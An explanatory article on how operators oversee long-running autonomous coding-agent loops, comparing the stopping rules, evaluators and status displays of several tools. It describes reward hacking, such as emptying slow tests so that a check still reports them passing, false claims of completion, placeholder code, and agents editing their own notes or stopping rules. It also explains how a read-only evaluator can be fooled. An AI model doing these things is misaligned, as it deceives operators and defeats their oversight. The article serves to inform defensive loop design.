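# Human oversight of long-running coding loops: what operators need to see and when to stop a run

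## What an unattended coding loop is and what its operator does

A coding agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it read files, change code and run commands. Normally it works on one request, returns an answer and waits for a person. A coding loop instead keeps restarting the agent on the same goal until a stopping rule ends the run, which may take a night or several days. Nobody approves the individual steps, but one person, the operator, is responsible for the result and can watch, redirect, pause or stop the run.

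### Three senses of "loop"

In ordinary programming, a loop is a control-flow instruction that repeats some lines of code until a condition changes, and it doesn't have to involve a model. For example, a script might retry a failed download five times.

Every coding agent also runs a loop of its own. The developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. The full record of actions and results is called the run's trajectory, and it is the least processed evidence an operator has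 of what happened.

This inner cycle ends when the model produces a final answer. A coding loop is the outer layer that begins there. *The Coming Loop*, by the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), describes a machine that takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops. The harness then determines whether the work should end there. If not, it continues the session, opens a new one with altered context, or passes the task to another machine. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, by Sandeco Macedo (2026), distinguishes the outer loop from the inner cycle because most academic work on agents concerns the inner cycle, and applying its lessons to the outer loop relies on analogy rather than measurement.

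### From a one-line script to a slogan

All three senses meet in the script that made the practice popular. Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gave it as a single line for the Unix command shell:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

An ordinary programming loop repeatedly calls an agent, which has its own inner loop, with the same prompt file and no stopping rule. Huntley named the technique Ralph, after the character in *The Simpsons*. VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from The Simpsons to the biggest name* dates the idea to roughly May 2025 and traces it to his frustration with needing a person in the middle. Dex Horthy (2026) writes in *A Brief History of Ralph* that he saw Huntley present it that June, and he dates the blog post to July. By September, Huntley had used the method to produce an entire programming language, as Willison (2025) reported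 in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*.

The large vendors built the idea into their products the following spring. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex on 30 April 2026, which Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Anthropic added a command of the same name to Claude Code in the week of 11 May. The slogan "You shouldn't be prompting coding agents anymore" came in June from the developer Peter Steinberger, whom Addy Osmani (2026) quoted in *Loop Engineering*. Steinberger advised designing loops that do the prompting. Macedo takes the slogan seriously but qualifies it a little, pointing out that a loop is still a repeated prompt with scaffolding around it.

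### The parts of a loop, in one overnight run

The scaffolding consists of a trigger, a goal, verification, a stopping rule and memory. Suppose a team runs a suite of automatic tests on every change to its software. The suite takes fourteen minutes, and an engineer wants it to take less than six by morning.

The trigger starts the run. Here the engineer types a command at seven in the evening, but a schedule or an event such as a new bug report could also start it. The goal is a suite that finishes in under six minutes with all 900 tests still passing. For verification, a script runs the suite three times after each cycle, takes the median time and counts the tests. The stopping rule ends the run when the suite reaches the goal, after four cycles in a row without a gain of ten seconds, after forty cycles in total, or when the bill reaches $50. The loop keeps its memory on disk because a cycle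 may start with an empty conversation. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) lists four memory stores in one popular implementation: the history of code changes, a progress log, the task list, and a file of lessons for later cycles.

In the first cycle, the agent finds that every test sets up its own database and changes the tests to share one. The script measures a run time of nine minutes with no failures, so the harness keeps the change. In the next cycle, the agent runs the tests in parallel. The time drops to five minutes, but eleven tests fail. The harness discards the change, and the agent records the failure in its notes so that a later cycle doesn't repeat it. This last step justifies using a loop, because Macedo's criterion requires the result of one cycle to change the next action. A job that does the same thing every night regardless of the result is a scheduled task.

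A coding loop depends mostly on its evaluator, the test, script or second model that judges whether the work meets the goal. Macedo ranks evaluators by rigor. Deterministic checks, such as a program's exit code, come first, followed by rules such as a code-style checker, then slower evidence from tests and real deployment, then a model's opinion against a rubric. A person's approval comes last, and he counts it as supervision, not verification. Osmani thinks the most useful structural choice in a loop is to separate the agent that writes the code from the one that checks it. He warns that even with this separation, a report that the work is "done" doesn't prove that it is.

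That warning also applies to a deterministic script. The agent could replace the bodies of the slow tests with statements that are always true, and the script would still report 900 passing tests, now in four minutes. This is reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. The usual defense is a held-out test, which the agent never sees. For the overnight run, this could be a dozen deliberately broken copies of the program, stored out of the agent's reach, on which a sound test suite should fail. The experiments in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) used the same principle. After the run, a separate scorer graded the saved result of every cycle on held-out data, and scripts searched the starting files for leaked answers.

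### How a run can end

"It stopped" is not much of a report. Macedo asks for named end states, and the overnight run could finish in any of these:

| End state | In the overnight run | What the operator faces |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The suite takes under six minutes and all tests pass | Changes to review |
| Nothing to do | The suite already took under six minutes at the start | No changes |
| Blocked | The agent needs access to a database that it cannot open | A permission to grant or refuse |
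| Stalled | Four cycles in a row brought no measurable gain | Partial work in need of a new idea, or an end |
| Out of budget | The bill reached $50 while times were still falling | Partial work that may only need more money |

This scheme never counts an error or an exhausted budget as success. The unsuccessful states call for different responses, so an operator who cannot tell a stalled run from a blocked one may pay for another night of the same failure.

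Early tools handled impossible tasks more crudely. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* reproduces the wording of Anthropic's official Ralph plugin, which forbade the agent to falsely declare completion, even if it believed the task was impossible. That is a reasonable guard against false success, but under the quoted wording, an agent with an impossible task has no truthful option except to carry on. A June 2026 note in the same post suggests adding a clause to any unattended goal that lets the agent document why the goal cannot be met.

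### Two kinds of self-improvement

Some coding loops build on their own results, and their makers call them self-improving. The word covers two rather different arrangements.

In the milder one, the loop keeps code changes that improve a score and discards the rest. The overnight run works this way, as does *karpathy/autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Its agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text held back from training. The loop runs about a hundred of these experiments a night. The agent may not edit the scoring code, and its instructions also stay as the operator left them.

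Other loops rewrite the instructions, notes or tools that the agent works with. In a modest example, Huntley lets the agent update a file on how to compile and run the project whenever it discovers a better command. More ambitious systems, described in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), edit their own prompts, memory and orchestration code, and one even changes its evaluators along with its agents. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) opens all the source code that runs the agent to revision, but keeps fixed the underlying model and the interface that calls it, executes commands and records the run. A designer can also let the component that proposes the edits edit itself. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), this can lead to better search tools but takes more compute, while confining edits to the task harness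 keeps the search predictable.

Predictability matters to an operator, and a loop is harder to predict when the agent can change the instructions that later cycles follow. Suppose the agent in the overnight run writes in its notes that the payment tests fail at random and that later cycles should ignore them. The operator can undo a bad code change by reverting one commit, but this note affects every cycle that reads it and remains in place even if the resulting code is undone. Scores also become harder to compare, because cycle 35 no longer runs under the same instructions as cycle 5. A rising score may reflect better code or only a habit that helps the agent pass the check. If the stopping rule is in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can change that too. The operator therefore needs to see changes to the agent's notes and rules as well as to its code.

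*Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent that edits its own prompts and procedures, illustrates the controls this calls for. The agent submits each proposed edit with the evidence, the root cause and the predicted fixes. A protected core checks that the edit touches at most twelve files, none of them belonging to the core, and then grades the edited version on both seen and held-out tasks. It rejects the edit if either score falls by more than 0.03 or if the cost exceeds one and a half times the previous version's. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the edit is held for a person to review before it goes live. I think it is right to call the operator when a result looks too good, because reward hacking produces such scores.

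### From approving actions to supervising a run

By default, coding agents ask for approval of almost every command. Willison (2025) argues in *Designing agentic loops* that this weakens their main strength, trying many things quickly, but he also warns that turning approvals off risks deleted files, stolen secrets and attacks launched from the user's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode removes the prompts before individual tool calls, and `/goal` removes the prompts between turns. With both on, the operator no longer has to check the run at any scheduled point.

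The operator therefore does much of the work before the run starts. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes this work as handing off first the check, then the stop condition, then the trigger, and finally the prompt. Limits have to replace whatever the operator gives up. When Willison wanted an agent to investigate slow start-up times on a hosting service, he created a separate account for that one job, capped it at five dollars, and issued a key that worked nowhere else.

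During a run, the operator watches for signs of trouble. Osmani looks for the same error recurring, a change much larger than the task warrants, and edits to critical files outside the task's scope. Huntley watches the agent's to-do list "like a hawk" and has thrown it out several times. He also warns that operators will sometimes wake to code that doesn't compile, and must then decide whether to reset to an earlier version or write new prompts to rescue the run.

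How closely an operator should watch a loop depends on the task. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, runs between five and ten agents a day and leaves documentation or test coverage largely to them, but keeps a close eye on anything near authentication, security or finance. He admits that he once read an agent's research but only skimmed its implementations, and almost pushed changes that would have made his project more complicated for little gain. Ronacher is less comfortable, and writes in *The Coming Loop* that he is no longer sure what his role is once another machine judges whether the work is done. Their disagreement is partly about the kind of work. Ronacher likes loops for porting code, performance experiments and security scans, but distrusts them for lasting code that he will one day have to explain to somebody.

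### Stopping too late and stopping too early

On the conference panel *The Great Loops Debate*, Howe, Horthy and colleagues (2026) observed that a loop can fail by running on or by announcing completion before the job is done. The first failure at least shows up on a bill. Huntley quoted $10.42 an hour for running a loop, without specifying the model or the billing basis. At that rate, a loop left running by mistake for a sixty-hour weekend costs about $625, and running several agents in parallel multiplies the cost.

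An unattended loop may do more harm through the code it writes than through the money it spends. Dex Horthy recounts Huntley's term "overbaking" for a loop that runs too long and adds features nobody requested, such as post-quantum cryptography. Ronacher complains of a problem that takes longer to notice, in which each cycle adds another small defense against errors until the program looks sturdier but people understand it less. Whoever reviews the code has to deal with all of this. Horthy's team liked the result of a six-hour refactoring run but never merged it because other changes had begun to conflict with it, and he came to prefer one small refactor each morning to fifty. The overnight example carries a further risk, because once the legitimate speed-ups run out, gutting the tests is one of the few ways left to lower the time.

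A run that stops too early may be marked as stalled or, wrongly, as successful. If it stops as stalled at two in the morning, with the suite at seven minutes and a good idea still untried, the operator loses some hours and has to restart it, but the notes and finished work are still on disk. A false success is worse because it gives the operator a reason to stop checking. Huntley found that Claude tended to write minimal and placeholder implementations. If a run ends with those and is marked as successful, the missing work is discovered later, perhaps by a user.

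No setting of the stopping rule avoids both ending sound runs too early and letting hopeless ones continue too long. A limit of two cycles without progress saves money on a hopeless run but ends a sound one that is slow, while a limit of twenty gives the slow run more time but spends more on the hopeless one.

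## What current tools show the operator and how they end a run

Tool makers have settled this trade-off in different ways. Their documentation describes these choices and the displays, warnings and commands that an operator gets. It is good evidence of how a tool is designed to work, but it doesn't show how often runs end in each way or whether anyone reads the displays. It also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's page on Claude Code's `/goal` command, as it stood in late November 2026, notes changes in five versions of the program. Codex's goals first appeared in version 0.128.0. By 18 November the program had reached version 0.170.0, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so older guides to goals may be wrong on details.

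### Setting a goal in Claude Code

In Claude Code, the operator sets a goal by typing `/goal` followed by a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The condition is also the agent's first instruction, so work begins at once. The agent works in turns, each ending where it would normally return its answer and wait. With a goal set, each turn is one cycle of the loop.

For the overnight run on the slow test suite, the engineer could write: "The timing script reports a median under six minutes and 900 passing tests, and `git status` lists no changed files outside the test set-up, or stop after 40 turns." This follows Anthropic's advice to name one measurable end state, the check that proves it, and anything that must not change.

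Setting a goal doesn't change which actions need approval, so an engineer who sets one and goes home without turning on auto mode may find the run waiting at its first unapproved command.

### An evaluator that only reads

After each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. This model is the evaluator, and it returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

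- **Not yet met:** the agent starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** Claude Code clears the goal and records a failure, with the reason.

The third verdict gives the loop a truthful way to exit, which the early Ralph plugin lacked. It also means that one mistaken judgment overnight can end a sound run.

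The evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the agent has brought into the conversation. If the agent runs the timing script, the evaluator can read the output. If the agent has also emptied the slow tests without displaying that change, the evaluator still sees "900 passed". The clause about `git status` helps only if the agent runs the command and its output appears. Anthropic presents the separate evaluator as an advantage because a fresh model, rather than the one doing the work, decides when the work is complete. This makes the decision more independent, but the fresh model still relies on evidence produced by the working agent. An operator who wants an independent check can add a Stop hook, which fires after every turn and can run a script.

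Limits on the length of a run have the same weakness. The operator writes a turn or time limit into the condition, the agent reports its progress against that limit, and the evaluator judges the report. The harness doesn't enforce the cap of 40 turns with a counter, so the cap depends on a model reading a number correctly. The status display includes token spend, but the page doesn't describe a token limit for a goal.

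### What the status display contains

Typing `/goal` alone shows the condition, the elapsed time, the number of turns evaluated, the tokens used and the evaluator's most recent reason. The transcript also keeps each verdict, and a keyboard shortcut opens the reason behind it. In their June post on loops, Anthropic's engineers also mention `/usage`, which breaks down recent usage by skill and subagent, and `/workflows`, which lists each agent's token use and lets the operator stop an agent.

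Elapsed time and token count show how much the run has used. Only the latest reason gives much information about progress, and it covers a single moment. If it reads "the median is 7 minutes 10 seconds, above the target," the suite may have come down from nine minutes in the past hour or been stuck at 7:10 since midnight. To find out which, the engineer has to go back through the earlier verdicts or have a script log the score after every turn.

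Claude Code's output can mislead an operator who checks a run only occasionally. When Claude Code resumes a session with an unfinished goal, it restores the condition but resets the turn count, the timer and the token baseline. A run that used 30 turns before an interruption and five after it will display five. In non-interactive mode, Claude Code prints only the final response by default, so a healthy run of several hours can look frozen unless the operator turns on streaming output.

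### How a Claude Code goal ends, pauses or waits

Errors can also end a run, and Claude Code distinguishes errors that need a person to step in from those that may resolve on their own. The retry and pause notices described here appear in interactive sessions starting with version 2.1.269.

| What happens in the run | What Claude Code does | What the operator does next |
|---|---|---|
| Several turns in a row contain no tool use | Stops the loop, prints a warning and keeps the goal | Sends a prompt, after which evaluation resumes |
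| The login fails, the credit runs out, the model is unavailable, or the conversation overflows even after compression | Clears the goal and prints the cause | Fixes the cause and sets the goal again |
| The server is overloaded or the connection drops | Retries up to three times, then pauses the goal | Nothing at first, then sends a message |
| A rate limit, a usage limit or a hook ends the turn | Pauses the goal and prints the cause | Sends a message, or waits if the session will continue when the usage limit resets |

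As an exception, the goal stays active when a desktop app or cloud service manages logins, because the host restores access itself.

The rule about tool use detects a lack of progress only crudely. It catches an agent that keeps answering the evaluator without using a tool, but it misses one that runs the same failing test forty times, because each run counts as tool use.

An agent may start a long command or hand part of the task to a subagent, then end its turn while that work continues. Claude Code then postpones the evaluation and, after 30 minutes, sends the agent a check-in that lists the running tasks, with instructions to read their output, keep waiting if they are progressing, and fix or stop any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, and any after that come every two hours. An idle interactive session starts at most three between the operator's prompts. If a test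 run hangs at 7 p.m. and the agent keeps deciding to wait, the check-ins arrive at about 7:30, 8:30 and 10:30, then stop until the operator sends another prompt. All three go to the agent, which may have misjudged the situation.

### Codex goals

OpenAI made goals generally available in Codex on 21 May 2026 and described work continuing "even across hours or days" (announcement reproduced in gihyo.jp, 2026). As in Claude Code, the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criterion (OpenAI, *Prompting*).

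Sources differ on which states a goal can be in. Vaughan's *Goal Mode* (2026) lists pursuing, paused, achieved, unmet and budget-limited. OpenAI's guide to goals lists active, paused, complete and budget-limited. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)*, a reading of the program's source code, adds blocked and usage-limited. "Complete" corresponds to Vaughan's "achieved", and "blocked" seems to have replaced "unmet", his term for an outside constraint that the agent cannot resolve.

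Codex differs most from Claude Code in who judges the work. In Codex, the working agent audits its own result. OpenAI instructs it to compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, before it marks the goal complete. The agent can rerun a test or open a file, which Claude Code's independent evaluator cannot do, but it is grading its own work. If a script can measure the goal, a script outside the agent's control is independent of the agent and can check the result directly.

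The Codex agent can also declare itself blocked. According to the tool description reproduced on the Chinese developer site CSDN, the same obstacle must recur for at least three consecutive goal turns, and the agent must be unable to continue without user input or an outside change. Difficulty, slowness, uncertainty, or a wish for clarification is not enough. If the operator resumes a blocked goal, the three-turn count starts again. In the overnight run, an agent without database access would spend three turns on the problem before stopping, whereas a single verdict of "impossible" ends a Claude Code goal. The Codex rule wastes a little more work on runs that are truly blocked, but it makes the agent less likely to give up too soon. Neither company's documentation gives an error rate for these judgments.

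Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal, or declare that the goal has reached its budget. According to Shi, the harness starts another turn only if the session is idle, no message from the user is waiting, the goal is active and within its limits, and the session is not in Plan mode, in which the agent may propose work but not carry it out. If one automatic turn passes without any counted activity, the harness suppresses the next. This stops an agent that produces only text sooner than Claude Code does, which waits "several turns", but neither check stops an agent that repeats a useless command.

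The Codex harness also keeps its own count of tokens and time during a run. When a token budget runs out, the harness has the agent wrap up instead of cutting it off. The run then counts as budget-limited, however close it came to its goal. In Shi's example, a goal of getting response time below 120 milliseconds remains unfinished if the budget runs out when response time is still 130 milliseconds.

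### What happens to the limits after a restart

Restarting a run can change its limits without the operator realizing it. According to Shi, Codex restores the usage it had already counted, and Vaughan notes that since version 0.133.0 a paused goal stays paused when the user reopens the session. OpenClaw, another agent harness, grants a fresh budget each time a budget-limited goal is resumed, according to its documentation, so an operator who resumes such a goal twice has authorized three times the original amount.

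A 31 October update to the Codex desktop app let users choose between resuming and staying paused when they reopened it after a quit or crash. From 10 November, the app automatically resumed eligible chats that had been active in the past 24 hours, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. The notes cover chats but not how goals behave, so for an operator who wants a run to stay stopped, explicitly pausing the goal is safer than relying on closing the window.

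### Watching a Codex run

OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists several commands the operator can use to check on a run. `/goal` shows the current goal, and `/status` shows the model, the approval policy, the folders the agent may write to and the token usage. `/diff` shows every change to the code, including new files that version control isn't tracking yet, and `/ps` lists background commands with up to three recent lines of output from each. The names of the stopping commands can confuse someone in a hurry, because `/stop` in Codex cancels background commands and `/goal pause` pauses the goal, while `/goal stop` in Claude Code removes the goal.

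OpenAI's *Follow a goal* gives mixed advice on how closely to monitor a run. It recommends asking for short progress reports that name the current checkpoint, what the agent has verified, what remains and whether it is blocked, and tightening the goal if the reports become vague. But it also calls a goal "a background task you don't need to monitor", because Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. The advice about progress reports seems sounder, since Codex is assessing its own work and the page gives no data on how often that assessment is right.

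### The Ralph plugin

Anthropic's packaged version of the Ralph loop ends a run much more simply. The operator supplies a prompt, a maximum number of iterations and a completion phrase, such as "DONE". Whenever the agent tries to exit the session, a hook blocks the exit and gives the agent the same prompt again, while the changed files and their version history remain in place. The loop ends when the agent outputs the phrase, when it reaches the maximum number of iterations, or when the operator types `/cancel-ralph`. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* lists 196,527 installs.

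The iteration cap is firmer than a turn limit that a model has to interpret, because it is a number given to the plugin. It limits cost only loosely, since one iteration may take two minutes and the next two hours. The completion phrase is weaker because it proves only that the agent wrote it. In a guide to long-running tasks, Anthropic describes the loop as asking the agent whether it is really done, and expects the agent to admit when the work falls short. The guide's example allows 20 iterations to reach an accuracy of 0.1%. If that run hits the cap, the operator knows that 20 attempts weren't enough, but not whether the agent was still improving, had stalled at iteration four or was missing a file.

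### Autoresearch and the instruction never to stop

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) sets no end point for the agent's run. The operator writes the agent's instructions in `program.md`, and the agent may edit only the training code, in `train.py`. Karpathy advises starting the agent with all permission checks disabled, so the limit on which file it may edit is only an instruction, with no approval prompt to enforce it.

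`program.md` tells the agent how to interpret results and what to do after a crash. It also tells the agent to favour simplicity, so a tiny gain isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, and deleting code without losing performance always counts as a win. Once the initial set-up is over, the agent is under the order "NEVER STOP", which the coding-tool company Verdent quotes. *Project Auto-World* (2026), a research system for building reasoning tests, reuses the passage and specifies that the agent must not ask "should I keep going?" or whether it has reached a good stopping point, because the human may be away. If the agent runs out of ideas, it should reread the papers and files, combine earlier near-misses and try more radical changes.

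The project's five-minute limit ends each training experiment, but the series continues until somebody interrupts it. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) cites an analyst who described the instructions as including a rule for when to stop looping and report.

The results are fair evidence for this design. Kahn reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments overnight. If improvements had arrived at random at the rate Karpathy saw, one in 35 experiments, a rule that stopped the run after four experiments without one would have had an 89% chance of ending it before the first improvement. Pausing at night to ask the operator a question would also have left the machine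 idle until morning.

Agents also often stop for no good reason. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), coding agents that were meant to run for tens of hours frequently ended their turn and waited for a message. Each time, the researchers sent an automatic reply asking them not to stop. After a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops, which hourly restarts helped prevent. The runs would have been short if the researchers had treated every pause as a considered decision. They expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents improve.

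An agent gets the same automatic "don't stop" whether it has paused out of habit or found a broken scoring script. If it is also forbidden to ask questions, it has no direct way to get a person's attention. The instruction also pushes the agent toward "more radical changes" just when the ordinary ideas have run out, which is risky when it is running unattended with its permissions disabled. And because the run has no end state, the operator who interrupts it in the morning gets a log of experiments but no statement of whether the search was still worthwhile.

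Some later projects still forbid the agent to wait for a human but give the run an end. *EnvOpt* (2026) tells a research agent that no human is watching and that it must not ask for confirmation. It also sets a spending budget and has the agent finish with a short report on what it tried, what helped, how cost and behavior changed, and what it would try next. *Project Auto-World* has a configured number of rounds, although its instructions also contain the older sentence about running until a human intervenes. Jiricek's variant of Karpathy's *autoresearch*, which has the same name, keeps the order never to stop but has the agent record questions for the human and continue with its best guess. Work can then continue overnight, but several hours of it may depend on a wrong guess.

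The case for not waiting for the operator is strong in Karpathy's experiment because each attempt is short, the loop can discard a bad change, and a fixed score determines what to keep. The case is weaker when the agent is unsure what the operator wants, because running more experiments won't resolve that. Autoloop, a project from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, leaves more of the schedule to people. The group says they set how often it runs and review and merge its work when they choose.

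### What fifty published loops specify

These four tools could be unusual, so it helps to know what people write when they design loops themselves. Macedo read all fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of reusable loops, and coded each by hand for its trigger, its kind of goal, its main form of verification and its end states. He sorted the verification by his ranking of evaluators, which he sets out as a five-level ladder:

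| Level | Main form of verification | Loops out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic check, such as an exit code | 25 |
| 2 | Rule, such as a code-style checker or a required format | 10 |
| 3 | Delayed evidence from tests, deployment or customers | 3 |
| 4 | A model's judgment against a rubric | 11 |
| 5 | A person's approval | 1 |

Levels 1 and 2 together account for 70% of the loops, and a model's judgment for 22%. Most of the loops in that 22% use one agent to do the work and another to judge it. Only one loop is at level 5, but Macedo found human approval somewhere in 36% of all the loops, mostly before actions that destroy data, spend money, or affect live systems or outsiders. In those loops, people leave routine checking to the software.

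Named end states are also fairly common, appearing in 74% of the loops. In the other 13 loops, the operator may learn only that the run is over. A person starts 78% of the loops by hand, and only 32% have persistent memory. Macedo concludes that designers have made more progress on knowing when work is done than on running without a person.

The percentages come from one catalogue, whose loops are not a random sample of those in use, and contributors probably tidied their loops before publishing them for others to copy. Macedo coded the entries alone and inferred some answers from ambiguous text, and he acknowledges that another reader might classify some loops differently. The boundary between levels 1 and 3 seems especially unclear, because he places test suites at level 3 and exit codes at level 1, but a test suite normally reports its result through an exit code. He also studied the specifications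 without running them, so he couldn't check whether a loop that names a "stalled" state actually detects a stall.

Macedo's ladder helps in interpreting what the tools report. A Claude Code goal may refer to a test with an exit code, but a model reads the conversation and decides whether to end the run, which puts that decision at level 4. Macedo warns designers not to present level 4 as level 1. An operator who sees "achieved" beside a goal about passing tests could easily mistake level 4 for level 1.

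### What the displays leave out

The tools report their own activity better than they report what has happened to the work. Both `/goal` commands show the elapsed time and token count, but neither guide describes a warning for an edited test or a file changed outside the task. In Codex, an engineer could find either change with `/diff`, but would have to think to run it and know what to look for. Autoresearch gives the clearest view of the score over time, because every experiment lasts five minutes and uses the same measure, but it has no rule for acting on the trend.

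An operator can fill some of these gaps before leaving the run unattended. For the overnight run, a script that the agent can't alter could record the median time, the number of tests and the list of changed files after every cycle. Having the agent compile this record is more convenient, but its accuracy then depends on the agent's honesty and care.

| Tool | What the operator can see | What stops or pauses it | What it leaves out |
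|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code `/goal` | Condition, time, turns, tokens and latest reason; earlier verdicts in the transcript | A verdict of met or impossible, several turns without tool use, certain errors, or the operator | Warnings about edited tests or stray files; a score trend; totals from before a resume |
| Codex goals | Goal, status and token usage; code changes and background commands on request | Completion, a repeated blocker, a token or usage limit, an inactive turn, or the operator | An independent evaluator; warnings about edited tests or stray files; a score trend |
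| Ralph plugin | The session itself, the changed files and their version history | The exact completion phrase, the iteration cap, or a cancel command | A check on the phrase; a cost limit; a separate ending for blocked or stalled work |
| Autoresearch | A log of experiments, with comparable scores | The operator's interruption | A total budget; named end states; questions from the agent; enforcement of the one-file rule |

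## The reasoning behind stopping rules

These tools still leave the operator to choose numbers: how many cycles to allow, how much to spend, and how many cycles without a gain to accept. All of these choices rest on one comparison. Another cycle is worth running only if

p × G > c + D + R

Here p is the chance that the cycle brings a real gain, G is the value of that gain, c is the cost of running the cycle, D is the expected damage from it, and R is the review work it adds.

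In the overnight run on the slow test suite, a budget of $50 over forty cycles allows $1.25 per cycle. Suppose that by midnight one cycle in five still finds a real speed-up, which the engineer values at $40. One cycle in fifty damages the tests in a way the script misses, and the repair costs $100. Each kept change takes ten minutes to review at $60 an hour. The next cycle is worth running because its expected benefit is $8, while its expected costs are $1.25 for the run, $2 for damage and $2 for review. It stops being worthwhile when the chance of finding a speed-up falls below about 11%. An engineer who counted only the $1.25 would continue until that chance fell below about 3%.

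These dollar figures are invented, and few operators could estimate p or G precisely. Still, a stopping rule that leaves out damage and review lets a loop run too long.

### Why looking one cycle ahead can be enough

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when such a short-sighted rule is good enough. Their loop keeps the best code found so far, with a score x between 0 and 1, and each further attempt costs c. At attempt k, the value of being at score x is

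V_k(x) = max{ βx, −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)] }

The first term is the value of stopping now, with β setting how much quality is worth. The second is the expected value after one more attempt, which produces the score x′, minus the cost of that attempt. The equation normally has to be solved backward from the last permitted attempt, but the paper proves a shortcut for loops in which a better score never leads to a worse next one and gains don't grow as the score rises. Such a loop should stop at the same score at every stage, including when only one attempt is left, so looking one attempt ahead gives the same answer as looking all the way to the end.

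Their measurements roughly fit these conditions. Three commercial models revised code for 50 programming tasks over ten rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while cost rose steadily. On 50 other tasks, the score threshold gave better value than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. The conditions fail when a cycle only makes a later improvement possible, for example by reorganizing code so that a later cycle can speed it up. The one-step rule would then stop too early.

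Gains also vary in size. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, replace p × G with the expected gain over the best score already kept:

E[max(Y − r, 0)]

Here r is the score already kept and Y is the score the current attempt would reach if continued. An attempt that ends below r counts as zero gain because the loop still has the earlier result. A small model trained on recorded runs uses the actions so far to predict the gain, and the attempt ends when the prediction is at or below a set threshold. The predictor is worth using only if the savings from stopping early outweigh both the resources needed to run it and the gains lost by ending good attempts.

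### When another cycle does harm

A poor attempt counts as zero only if the loop can recognize it and go back. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, consider loops that may replace good work with bad. Let b be the probability that the current solution is correct, α the chance that a repair fixes an incorrect one, and β, now with a different meaning, the chance that a repair breaks a correct one. One more repair changes the probability of a correct solution by

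(1 − b)α − bβ

Suppose a patch is sound with probability b, and a repair fixes a broken patch with probability α and breaks a sound one with probability β. The expected gain from another repair is zero at b = α/(α + β). If repairs fix 30% of broken patches and break 10% of sound ones, the break-even point is 75%. Above that level of confidence, another repair is expected to do harm even if it takes no time or money.

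The break-even point in the experiments ranged from 95% down to 29%, so no fixed number of repairs suited every case. On school mathematics problems under favorable conditions, five rounds of repair raised a small model's share of correct answers from 74% to 87.5%. With a mismatched prompt, five rounds lowered that share from 70% to 11.6%. Stopping by the formula gave 72.2%, which was not clearly better than making no repairs.

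The formula needs a verifier that can tell good answers from bad. When one verifier could barely tell them apart, the rule's estimates failed and accuracy fell to 22.3%. A cruder safeguard kept accuracy at 79.3% by replacing the current answer only if a new one won at least five more of eight verifier votes. The overnight run's script provides a similar safeguard by discarding failed changes, but it protects only against damage it can measure.

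Macedo suggests tracking the cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that pass verification. At $1.25 per cycle, an accepted change costs $6.25 when one cycle in five succeeds and $25 when one in twenty does. In a healthy loop, this figure stays flat or falls. It leaves out review work, which is harder to automate and adds another $10 of the reviewer's time per change in the overnight example.

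### Why a run needs several stops

The one-step rule would be enough on its own if the operator knew every term in it. In practice, operators don't, so a loop needs several cruder stopping rules that fail in different ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists five, and the overnight run shows what each one adds.

| Stop | What it catches | Why the other stops miss it |
|---|---|---|
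| Goal met | The suite reaches 5 minutes 50 seconds in cycle 7 | The run is cheap and still improving |
| Cycle cap | Every cycle saves another eleven seconds through a small change that somebody must review | Each gain resets the no-progress count, and the goal and budget remain out of reach |
| Budget | One cycle starts dozens of subagents and spends $50 | It counts as only one cycle |
| No progress | Cheap cycles try idea after idea without a gain | The cap and the budget act much later |
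| Fatal error | The timing script crashes | Without a score, the loop may record four barren cycles and report a stall |

A no-progress detector cannot replace the cap. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a rule that stops a loop when successive drafts barely change in meaning for several rounds. The paper still keeps an unconditional cap, because nothing guarantees that a model's drafts will settle. The risk that a loop won't stop is greater when the model's own output decides whether it continues. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces one such case, where each pass also lengthened the message history.

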